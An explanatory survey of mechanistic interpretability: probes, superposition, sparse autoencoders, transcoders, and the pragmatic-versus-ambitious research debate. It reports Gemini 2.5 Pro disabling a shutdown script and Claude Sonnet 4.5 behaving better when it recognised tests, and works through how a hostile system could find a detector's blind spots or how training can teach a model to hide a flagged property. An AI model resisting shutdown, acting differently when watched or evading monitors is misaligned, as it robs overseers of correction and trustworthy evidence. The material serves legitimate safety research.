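# Research agendas in mechanistic interpretability: the near-term and long-term goals

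## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and its two goals

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies a neural network's internal parts to work out what the network computes. It began with networks that classify images. Around 2021, some researchers in the field turned to large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents. Companies, universities and non-profits all do this research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's unsolved questions, and its contributors include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and several non-profits.

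Mechanistic interpretability has two goals. The near-term goal is to understand what existing networks compute and to make the methods work on the largest ones. The long-term goal is to find out whether that understanding would still be reliable if the network were highly capable and might be working against the people examining it. A method can serve the near-term goal well but contribute very little to the long-term one.

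### Why a network is opaque

Anyone who has a copy of a network can print every number in it. These numbers include *weights*, which are set during training and then stay fixed, and *activations*, which the network computes afresh for each input. A *neuron* computes its activation by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding up the results and, in a common design, replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 0.5 and 0.3 has an activation of 0.7. If it receives 0.1 and 0.9, the total is −0.7, so the activation is 0. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer uses the output of earlier layers. In a network that classifies photographs, one layer may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a later layer may combine them into a detector for dog heads.

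This arithmetic is simple, but it doesn't show why any step is there. In ordinary software, somebody wrote each step for a purpose. Training instead starts from random weights, often billions of them, and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's errors on example data. Nothing in that procedure favours an arrangement that people can follow. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". So we can see the activation of 0.7, but no document states what it stands for or which later steps depend on it.

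### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Sometimes a single neuron has an obvious meaning. Early work on image networks found neurons that respond to cars and traced how they do it. A car neuron takes input from neurons that respond to wheels, and is activated by wheels in the lower part of the car. In language models such neurons are rare, and most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the model's own state that the network represents. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. Amodei's examples include a feature for "genres of music that express discontent".

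A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, if someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" then jointly activate "Austin".

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. For example, researchers might record a network's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then fit a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful ones. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are "really simple, really boring" and that they work. But they can be wrong. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that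 sounded harmful. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes a subtler error. A probe will find a "dog detector" in a layer that has only snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog very well, even though the network has not yet combined them.

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and references to the bridge kept appearing in conversations about other things.

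Probes and steering are *white-box* methods, since they need access to the model's internals. *Black-box* methods use only inputs, outputs and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) used a black-box method to find out why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model could not reconcile the order to finish the problems with the order to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

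### Superposition

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

In a layer with two neurons, each state is a point on a plane. Three features can be represented as arrows of length 1 in this plane, at 120 degrees to one another. A feature's reading is the dot product of the state with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the state extends in the arrow's direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1. The other two features have readings of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, although neither is present. Replacing negative readings with zero removes both errors.

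If features 1 and 2 are active together, each contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to the other's, so each reading is only 0.5.

| Active features | Raw readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A better decoder could correct the middle row by solving for the two strengths. In the last row, the three arrows cancel and leave the same state as when no feature is active, so no decoder can correct it.

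Overlap therefore causes few errors when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features appears independently in one input out of 100. Two or more then coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, and the readings are exact on all the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found this tradeoff in very small trained networks. When a network with two dimensions was given five features that were nearly always active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

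The toy networks ran on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions are turned 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, each of the two neurons responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap. In both cases the single neuron is the wrong unit, and researchers have to find the directions before they can explain anything. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of candidate features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

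### What would count as success

The near-term goal is met if explanations are accurate on the inputs that a model usually receives. An accurate explanation must be more than a plausible label. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest, a decoder can read the feature from the activations better than chance. At the fifth, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the mechanism that the explanation describes. At the highest, the explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used in building it. Explanations of that quality for most of the important parts of a large model would be a near-term success, even if they occasionally failed.

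The long-term goal needs explanations that hold in the worst case. Olah observes that people concerned with safety want to be able to say things like "a model will never lie". Machine learning, however, normally deals in averages over expected inputs. If F is the set of inputs on which an explanation fails, the average-case standard requires that an input drawn from the usual distribution fall in F with a probability below some small number ε. The worst-case standard requires that F contain no input that could lead to serious harm. An explanation can meet the average-case standard for every positive ε and still fail on a large set of inputs that never occur in the usual distribution. In the example of the three arrows, the readings fail on 3 inputs in 10,000 if the inputs arrive by chance, but on every input if somebody is free to pick ones that contain two features at once.

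A network's internal form can shift as well as its inputs. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, imagines a tool that shows whether a model cares about gold coins. Developers might train the model until the tool no longer shows that it does. The model may then have stopped caring about gold coins, or it may still care in a form that the tool misses. Training pressure alone can produce the second outcome, without any scheming by the model. A model that understood the tool could also evade it with a simple policy, such as thinking about deception only rarely.

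Hubinger also distinguishes asking what a chosen part of a model does from asking whether a property exists anywhere in the model. The second question is much harder, because researchers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

### A detector that misses one case in 1,000

Suppose a detector reads a model's activations and flags 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions. If harmful actions occur by accident, with no connection to the detector's weak spots, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being missed, and the chance of missing at least one of ten is about 1%. With a second detector that has the same miss rate and independent errors, the chance that both miss an action is one in a million.

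Now suppose the examined system can choose among a million ways to carry out the harmful action, and the detector misses 1,000 of them. If the system knows one of those 1,000, it can use that one every time, and the detector will catch none of its actions, even though the miss rate over the full million is still one in 1,000. Adding the second detector leaves about one way that escapes both, and a system that can find it will still avoid detection every time.

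The risk depends largely on how the system can search for a way past the single detector. If it can test its actions against a private copy, picking ways at random, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average and has a 63% chance of success within the first 1,000. If every attempt is live, the first will almost certainly expose it. To judge how safe the detector is, a developer would have to consider both how often the detector errs and what the system can learn about it.

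Current detectors miss well over one case in 1,000, even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents did very well on the usual measure, scoring a randomly chosen falsified case above a randomly chosen neutral one 97.9% of the time. But with its threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%.

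Researchers disagree about how high to set the bar for the long-term goal. A common argument is that interpretability is the realistic route to high reliability, because a deceptive system can say whatever its examiners want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that outward behaviour is weak evidence, but argues that interpretability has equally deep weaknesses, including superposition, errors in its tools and the difficulty of proving an absence. He loosely defines "highly reliable" as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either white-box or black-box methods will reach that level for systems far smarter than people. He would still use interpretability as one imperfect defence among several, since it may catch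 what the others miss. Hubinger sets the bar higher, arguing that safety requires that no part of the model be dangerous, and that knowing one part is safe does not establish this. These positions are compatible as descriptions of the methods, but they differ on whether catching a hostile system some of the time achieves the goal or only lowers the odds of disaster.

### Why the two goals need different evidence

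Researchers can test near-term claims directly because the model exists, its usual inputs are available, and anyone with access can change a feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. More tests give stronger evidence. But these tests are often too easy. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) note that most use clean text, and show in five model families that small rewordings change which features appear active.

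The system that the long-term goal concerns does not yet fully exist, but current models have some of its abilities. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, in part because the model could often tell that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). After researchers subtracted the model's internal direction for this awareness, the rate was about 8%. Learning how the researchers' tools work and arranging its internals to defeat them would be much harder for a model than recognising a test.

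So researchers rely on *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real aim, but a proxy can diverge from that aim. The Google DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but fail on strategic deception. Deliberate attacks on the methods give more relevant evidence, and theory would too. For instance, in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope for a proof that there is a limit to how much the details an explanation ignores can change behaviour.

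Good results on ordinary inputs do not fill the gap, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows with probes for truth. Researchers fitted the probes in settings where a model was supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer there was always the answer the task called for, so the researchers could not tell from the data which of the two the probes had learned to read. On a model that had been trained with rewards for answering falsely, the probes scored near zero on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so they had the answers almost exactly backwards. Fitting new probes on a mixture of truthful and deceptive settings raised the score to a perfect 1. But this required known examples of deception, and researchers may have none for a future system that hides its deception well.

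## What research groups say they are trying to achieve

Researchers cannot yet test their methods on the systems that the long-term goal concerns, so they choose projects partly based on arguments about what will matter later. Several have published these arguments. Although such documents reliably indicate what a group wants, they provide little evidence that its plan will work. Olah, for example, described everything in *Interpretability Dreams* as "extremely speculative and uncertain".

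Since 2023, teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both shifted their stated aims from understanding networks completely to working on more immediate problems. Other researchers still think complete understanding is worth pursuing, while at least one prominent critic thinks it was never a worthwhile goal.

### The original plan

In 2023 Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted to solve superposition before dealing with the size of the models, because large networks are easy to misread, as the probe's false "dog detector" shows. A claim about a small enough circuit is safer because it comes down to mathematics that other people can check. Olah compared this to the way mathematicians rarely work from axioms directly but can go back to them when a claim is in doubt.

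That leaves the problem of scale, since a large model may have millions of features or more. Olah hoped the features would turn out to be organised. Anthropic had found neurons in language models that each seemed to respond to one word in one language. If a model has a feature for each of 1,000 words in each of 20 languages, that makes 20,000 features, but a person who knows the pattern can describe them all with a list of the words and a list of the languages. Olah also hoped to find larger structures, comparable to the organs of a body, and features that recur across models, so that researchers would not have to start again with each new one.

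The other way to cope with scale is to have AI do the interpreting. Olah thought this might be necessary but preferred to avoid it. If one model audits another, somebody still has to decide whether to trust the auditor, and the ways of avoiding that problem might make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. By the end of 2025, the Google DeepMind team had listed investigations by AI agents among the field's successes.

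The plan's last step was the worst-case claim that a model will never lie. Olah proposed that researchers with a complete list of the model's features could go through each one and so, in some sense, cover everything the model might do. Olah said this had "a significant chance of not working".

Sparse autoencoders then seemed to offer a way past superposition, so researchers could plan the remaining steps. They would extract the features in each layer and train components to compute each layer's features from those of the layer before, until the whole network ran in terms of features. They would group connections that often work together into larger units. An AI would describe each unit, then revise the description using those of neighbouring units. Finally, people or programs would search the result for combinations of features that lead to harmful behaviour. The weakness of such a plan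 is that errors carry over from each step to the next. If the replacement for each of 50 layers kept 99% of what mattered, and the losses compounded, the full replacement would keep only about 60%.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* came out in January 2025, and its contributors soon pursued different research directions. Three of them, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, signed the announcement of Google DeepMind's change of direction at the end of that year, and another, Jack Lindsey, announced Anthropic's. Sharkey and colleagues' list therefore shows what people in the field agreed was unsolved, but not that they agreed on which problems to work on.

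### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei's essay says Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He called this an "MRI for AI". Developers would scan a model, train it to correct any problems they found, and scan it again to check whether the training had worked. Amodei expected these scans to become a key part of how developers test and release the most capable models.

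He was worried because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before his earliest date for the MRI. He asked for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to China. He thought the controls might give the United States a lead of a year or two, which it could use to work on interpretability. Even a two-year lead would be shorter than the gap between these dates, though the date ranges are loose.

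The 2027 target is hard to score because Amodei doesn't give a detection rate or a list of the problems that count. A team also usually can't know how many faults a model has, so if it finds 60, it can't tell whether the total is 100 or 1,000. Researchers can plant faults and count how many the team finds, but this only measures detection of the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

The comparison with medicine is also weak in one respect. Training a model against the scan can change a fault so that the scan no longer detects it, as in Hubinger's example of the gold coins, whereas a tumour doesn't change in response to being scanned.

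### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

On December 1, 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Their overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to "go well", where AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They now typically begin a project by picking a smaller goal that serves this aim, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They measure progress on a proxy task, try the simplest methods first, and aim to find out within about two weeks whether an open-ended exploration is productive.

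The team also widened the kind of work it does. It used to want research that was both mechanistic (using a model's internals) and interpretability (helping people understand the model). Now either is enough. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness qualifies because it used the model's internals, although it explained little about them. Explaining a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning also qualifies, even though this doesn't involve the internals. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up. It is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but thinks the new approach has a better chance of making AGI go well.

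Four days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao wants to understand fully how networks work and proposes starting with small models. Gao expects researchers to learn a lot about how to produce an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model. Gao was speaking personally, not for OpenAI's team.

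Anthropic's announcement came a year later, on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of fully understanding models' mechanisms, but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That means monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted actions, alongside some basic science of how models think and generalise.

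Besides recent incidents, another reason for the change is that black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He expects black-box methods to become less effective, and concludes that researchers urgently need tools that read activations. One of Google DeepMind's arguments in 2025 was almost the opposite, that interpretability researchers should use black-box methods more because the team had been "pleasantly surprised" by how well they worked. Lindsey's team and Google DeepMind's both ended up doing practical work on current models.

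The two announcements are not independent verdicts against complete understanding, because the Google DeepMind team used work by Lindsey's group as its main example and thanked Lindsey for commenting on the draft and influencing its thinking. A change of priorities also doesn't prove that the old goal is impossible, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that more ambitious goals might work with time and investment. The Google DeepMind team denies that it changed course to prove itself useful to Google. That may well be true, but readers can't verify from a statement of aims what role commercial pressure played.

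Anthropic may still meet Amodei's target despite its shift, because a team can detect most problems without fully explaining the model. Better monitors may be the quicker way to detect them.

### Two meanings of "long-term"

When Lindsey calls the earlier programme long-term, the long-term goal he means is complete understanding. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda discusses a different distant goal, catching a very capable system that is trying to deceive its examiners. Olah connected the two goals by treating a complete list of features as the route to a guarantee. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also connects them, in its entry *Reverse engineering*, which lists the worst case as the target of that research.

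But a group can pursue either goal without the other. Somebody could explain every step in a small network that adds numbers and learn nothing about hostile systems. A developer can also try to catch a hostile system with tools that give only a partial view, as Nanda recommends. He sees three options for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: not building it, relying on less advanced AI researchers to find better methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and improving the odds as far as possible. His plan to use a range of imperfect monitors and tests falls under the third option.

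Two programmes from 2026 show that the ambitious aim has both a near-term and a long-term version. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes to understand existing networks by studying their neurons and circuits directly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on theory, is concerned with disasters too rare to show up in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the procedure ARC hopes for. Researchers would watch for structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to improve a method that estimates the model's behaviour, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. They wouldn't need any examples of the model behaving catastrophically.

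The table uses "long-term" only for reliability, and "ambitious" for the aim of a complete or nearly complete account.

| | Near-term: understand current models | Long-term: stay reliable against a capable, possibly hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Cammarata's study of neurons; Gao's interpretable GPT-1; Anthropic's earlier programme; Amodei's 2027 target | Olah's worst-case claims; Amodei's "MRI for AI"; Winer's estimates of catastrophic failure |
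| Pragmatic | Lindsey's work on monitoring and root causes | Google DeepMind's proxy tasks for future models; Nanda's range of imperfect defences |

Some of these placements are debatable. Amodei's 2027 target is pragmatic, since it is to detect only most problems, but he expected to reach it by mapping features and circuits. Google DeepMind is on the right, even though its daily work is on current models, because the team treats those models as stand-ins for later ones. *Open Problems* has no cell because its contributors include people from both rows.

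### The case for the pivot

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the timing of AGI as uncertain, but considers 2 to 5 years likely enough to place special value on work that pays off in that period. More generally, it aims for results within about 10 years. It favours frequent checks against measurable tasks even if AGI is 20 years away, arguing that long projects make faster progress when researchers break them into shorter ones.

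They also point out that partial understanding has already been useful. The researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and their most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. If that is typical, many safety problems may not require a complete account. But this is one case, and the team chose it because it illustrates the point unusually well.

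Finally, progress towards completeness has disappointed the team. One difficulty is superposition, especially where features spread across several layers. Models now also work as agents that hold long conversations and use other software, so researchers have to explain more than a single pass through the network. Another difficulty is *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. Suppose a part adds 10 points to the model's score for the right answer, and a backup adds 7 points once that part is gone. The researcher measures a drop of 3 and concludes that the part hardly matters. Methods that split activations into features also leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. The team also doubts that networks designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the largest models.

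The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the clear structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is content to ignore the tail or find limits on its influence. That seems sensible for the near-term goal, but less so for the long-term goal, because the rare inputs on which an explanation fails could be the ones where the unexplained tail matters.

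Nanda had once hoped for much more, but Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, says he warned that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion and thinks the field misread its main evidence for superposition. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network used in much of the early work, was easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret with ordinary improvements to the design and no change in size or training data. Cammarata also reports that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this holds up, it removes a large obstacle from the Google DeepMind team's list. Self-repair and the complexity of agents would remain, since someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing what thousands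 of them do together over a long task.

### Whether understanding carries over to future systems

Gao argues for a complete account mainly because it should remain useful after the models researchers study now are replaced. AGI will probably look very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, like a program fixed by changing settings at random until the error went away. Someone who knows why the method works can better predict which changes would break it.

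Gao also compares interpretability to debugging. A programmer who prints a few values at a time builds up a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture over many runs. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding could similarly help tell apart two explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as whether or not a model is scheming.

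Gao argues that there are good ways to measure progress in such research. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those that its written explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also disable everything outside a circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao's group has found tiny circuits that pass this second test in models it trained to have few connections. On the strictest tests that Gao knows of, however, every existing method scores exactly zero. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for progress. It also means that researchers can't yet use those tests to compare methods, so they have to rely on less strict tests.

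The older essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects more directly to Gao's hopes, arguing that interpretability has mostly explained models after the fact and has rarely predicted anything about later ones. The Google DeepMind team also says that much of the field's work doesn't transfer well, except on topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant for years and across different model designs. It expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look fairly similar to current language models. That view favors studying today's best models closely. Gao's case is stronger if the next systems are very different, provided that researchers can tell in advance which parts of their knowledge will still apply.

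Pragmatic methods often find a signal, such as a probe's reading, and then use it to improve the model. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this creates pressure for the model to hide whatever the signal detects, which is a concern with hostile systems. Using the signal only to compare training methods does less damage than training on it directly, but the commenter expects some damage either way, and therefore a limit on how useful these methods can be. Complete understanding might raise that limit, because developers could find the cause of a problem and correct it there, but the methods this would require don't exist yet.

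### Whether anyone could hold a full account

Another commenter on Gao's essay doubts that "full understanding" is achievable. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, that person would have to know all the detail the model has learned about the world. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is roughly the size of a million long novels. If training has used the weights efficiently, a full description of the model can't be much shorter than that. Even if human concepts made the description 100 times shorter, it would still fill about 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one a day.

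A person could instead look up the relevant details for each question. The commenter replies that to be certain of an answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which is the same problem of proving an absence that Hubinger raises. The remaining option is to accept answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter was once more hopeful about this option, but thinks self-repair makes it hard in practice and asks why anyone would still call it ambitious. The commenter still likes most of the research described as ambitious and wants it to continue. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but defends the attempt as a risky one that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

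Winer's procedure avoids part of the difficulty because an algorithm would use the account of the model, so nobody would have to read it. People would then need a reason to trust the algorithm. The last step, in which developers train the model to lower its estimated risk, also raises the gold-coin problem, since the training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

### Curiosity and planning

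In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects more to how Google DeepMind reached its conclusions than to the conclusions themselves. He argues that people who choose projects by their expected impact within 10 years will tend to miss the most important discoveries, which he thinks usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

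Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could prevent a catastrophe. The disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Ngo doesn't believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles, and puts the chance of doom below 50%. He wants research whose success people could recognize in advance. Shah accepts that incremental methods might solve the problem without anyone being able to know this beforehand. Their dispute is therefore partly about whether the long-term goal requires assurance or only better odds.

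Examples such as Newton are weak evidence, since curious people who failed are mostly forgotten. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that created the danger. But Ngo's view has support inside the field. Olah wrote in 2023 that researchers would do better to follow their own tastes than to reason backwards from safety goals, because the field didn't yet understand enough to plan that way. Lindsey's group at Anthropic still worked partly this way in 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during research. The Google DeepMind team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory work but doubts that most readers could safely copy the group's approach.

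The Google DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though its members disagree about how much. Their recommendation is meant for the next researcher choosing what to work on, and it depends on how many people already do each kind of work, which the team says is hard to judge. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research programmes, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering. These figures support the team's impression that more people work on reverse-engineering, but they are rough, and the survey lists some people, including Lee Sharkey, under both headings.

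Some researchers want to combine the approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Nanda and Gao, credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in real behaviour and data, but says that each side misses something important. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, by contrast, rejects any compromise and tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

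### Whether the ambitious goal was a mistake from the start

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. He blames the field's long devotion to it partly on a "genius worship culture" around Olah.

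Hendrycks made the prediction early, which counts somewhat in his favour. But the ambitious programme isn't finished, and one team's decision to leave it is also what we would expect if the work were hard and likely to produce results late. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to a broader criticism, that interpretability has led to no major innovations. One of its examples is from 2013, when two researchers used a method for explaining an image classifier to build a better one. Such examples show that interpretability can improve AI systems, but not that it can make them safe.

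The better reply to Hendrycks comes from the team that stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Its members say the skills and tools they developed in that work transfer well to practical safety problems. If so, the effort was not wasted, even if the original goal was out of reach. But they might have learned as much, and sooner, by starting with the practical problems.

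## Breaking large models into features and circuits

The attempt to reverse-engineer models completely produced tools that split a large model's activations into features and trace how those features affect one another. Researchers have run these tools on commercial models since 2024. It is less clear how much of a model the tools explain, and since October 2026 some researchers have argued that splitting the activations was unnecessary.

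### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to copy the activations of the model under study through a code in which nearly every number is zero.

The *encoder* takes the activations x from one layer, multiplies them by learned weights, adds an offset and replaces negative results with zero. This gives the *sparse code* f, which has one number for each feature in the SAE's list, or *dictionary*. The *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's number and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x:

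f = max(0, E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and b and c are offsets. Training adjusts all four to reduce a loss, which in its common form is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and researchers choose λ to set how much accuracy to give up for a sparser code. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy x perfectly using a mixture of thousands of features that people couldn't interpret.

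The earlier example of two neurons and three features at 120 degrees shows how an SAE can copy a state inaccurately. Suppose the SAE has learned the three arrows and its offsets are zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the code is (1, 0, 0) and the copy is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder then produces a state half as long as the real one, with a squared error of 0.25.

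The penalty also introduces an error. With λ at 0.2, copying feature 1 exactly gives a loss of 0.2. A code of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.19, with 0.01 from the reconstruction error and 0.18 from the penalty, so training favours a code that is 10% too low.

The SAE learns features without labels, so researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have another AI do it.

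In 2023 Anthropic tried this on a single-layer language model and split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 the company trained three SAEs on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features, and found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way. However, SAEs of that period reconstructed activations poorly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A rise in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing power.

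### From features to circuits

An SAE describes the state of a layer but not how the model computed it. To study the computation, researchers use *transcoders*, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *attention* layers move information between tokens, and its *MLP* layers, which contain the neurons, process the information at each token. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers take their input from that total. A transcoder learns to turn an MLP layer's input into the same output as the layer itself, but with few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. For the third layer, the approximation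 is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers, and D₁₃ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer 3. The loss again combines reconstruction error, summed over all layers, with a sparsity penalty. This penalty passes each feature's activity through the function tanh, which levels off at 1. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one, so training has less reason to shrink strong readings.

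Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for an 18-layer test model. They tested it on varied prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy tokens wouldn't inflate the score, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% (0% would be a perfect copy). For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, the error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

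Errors also build up from layer to layer, so the researchers patch the replacement model separately for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add *error nodes*, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. The patched model then produces exactly the same output as the original. Because the patch guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

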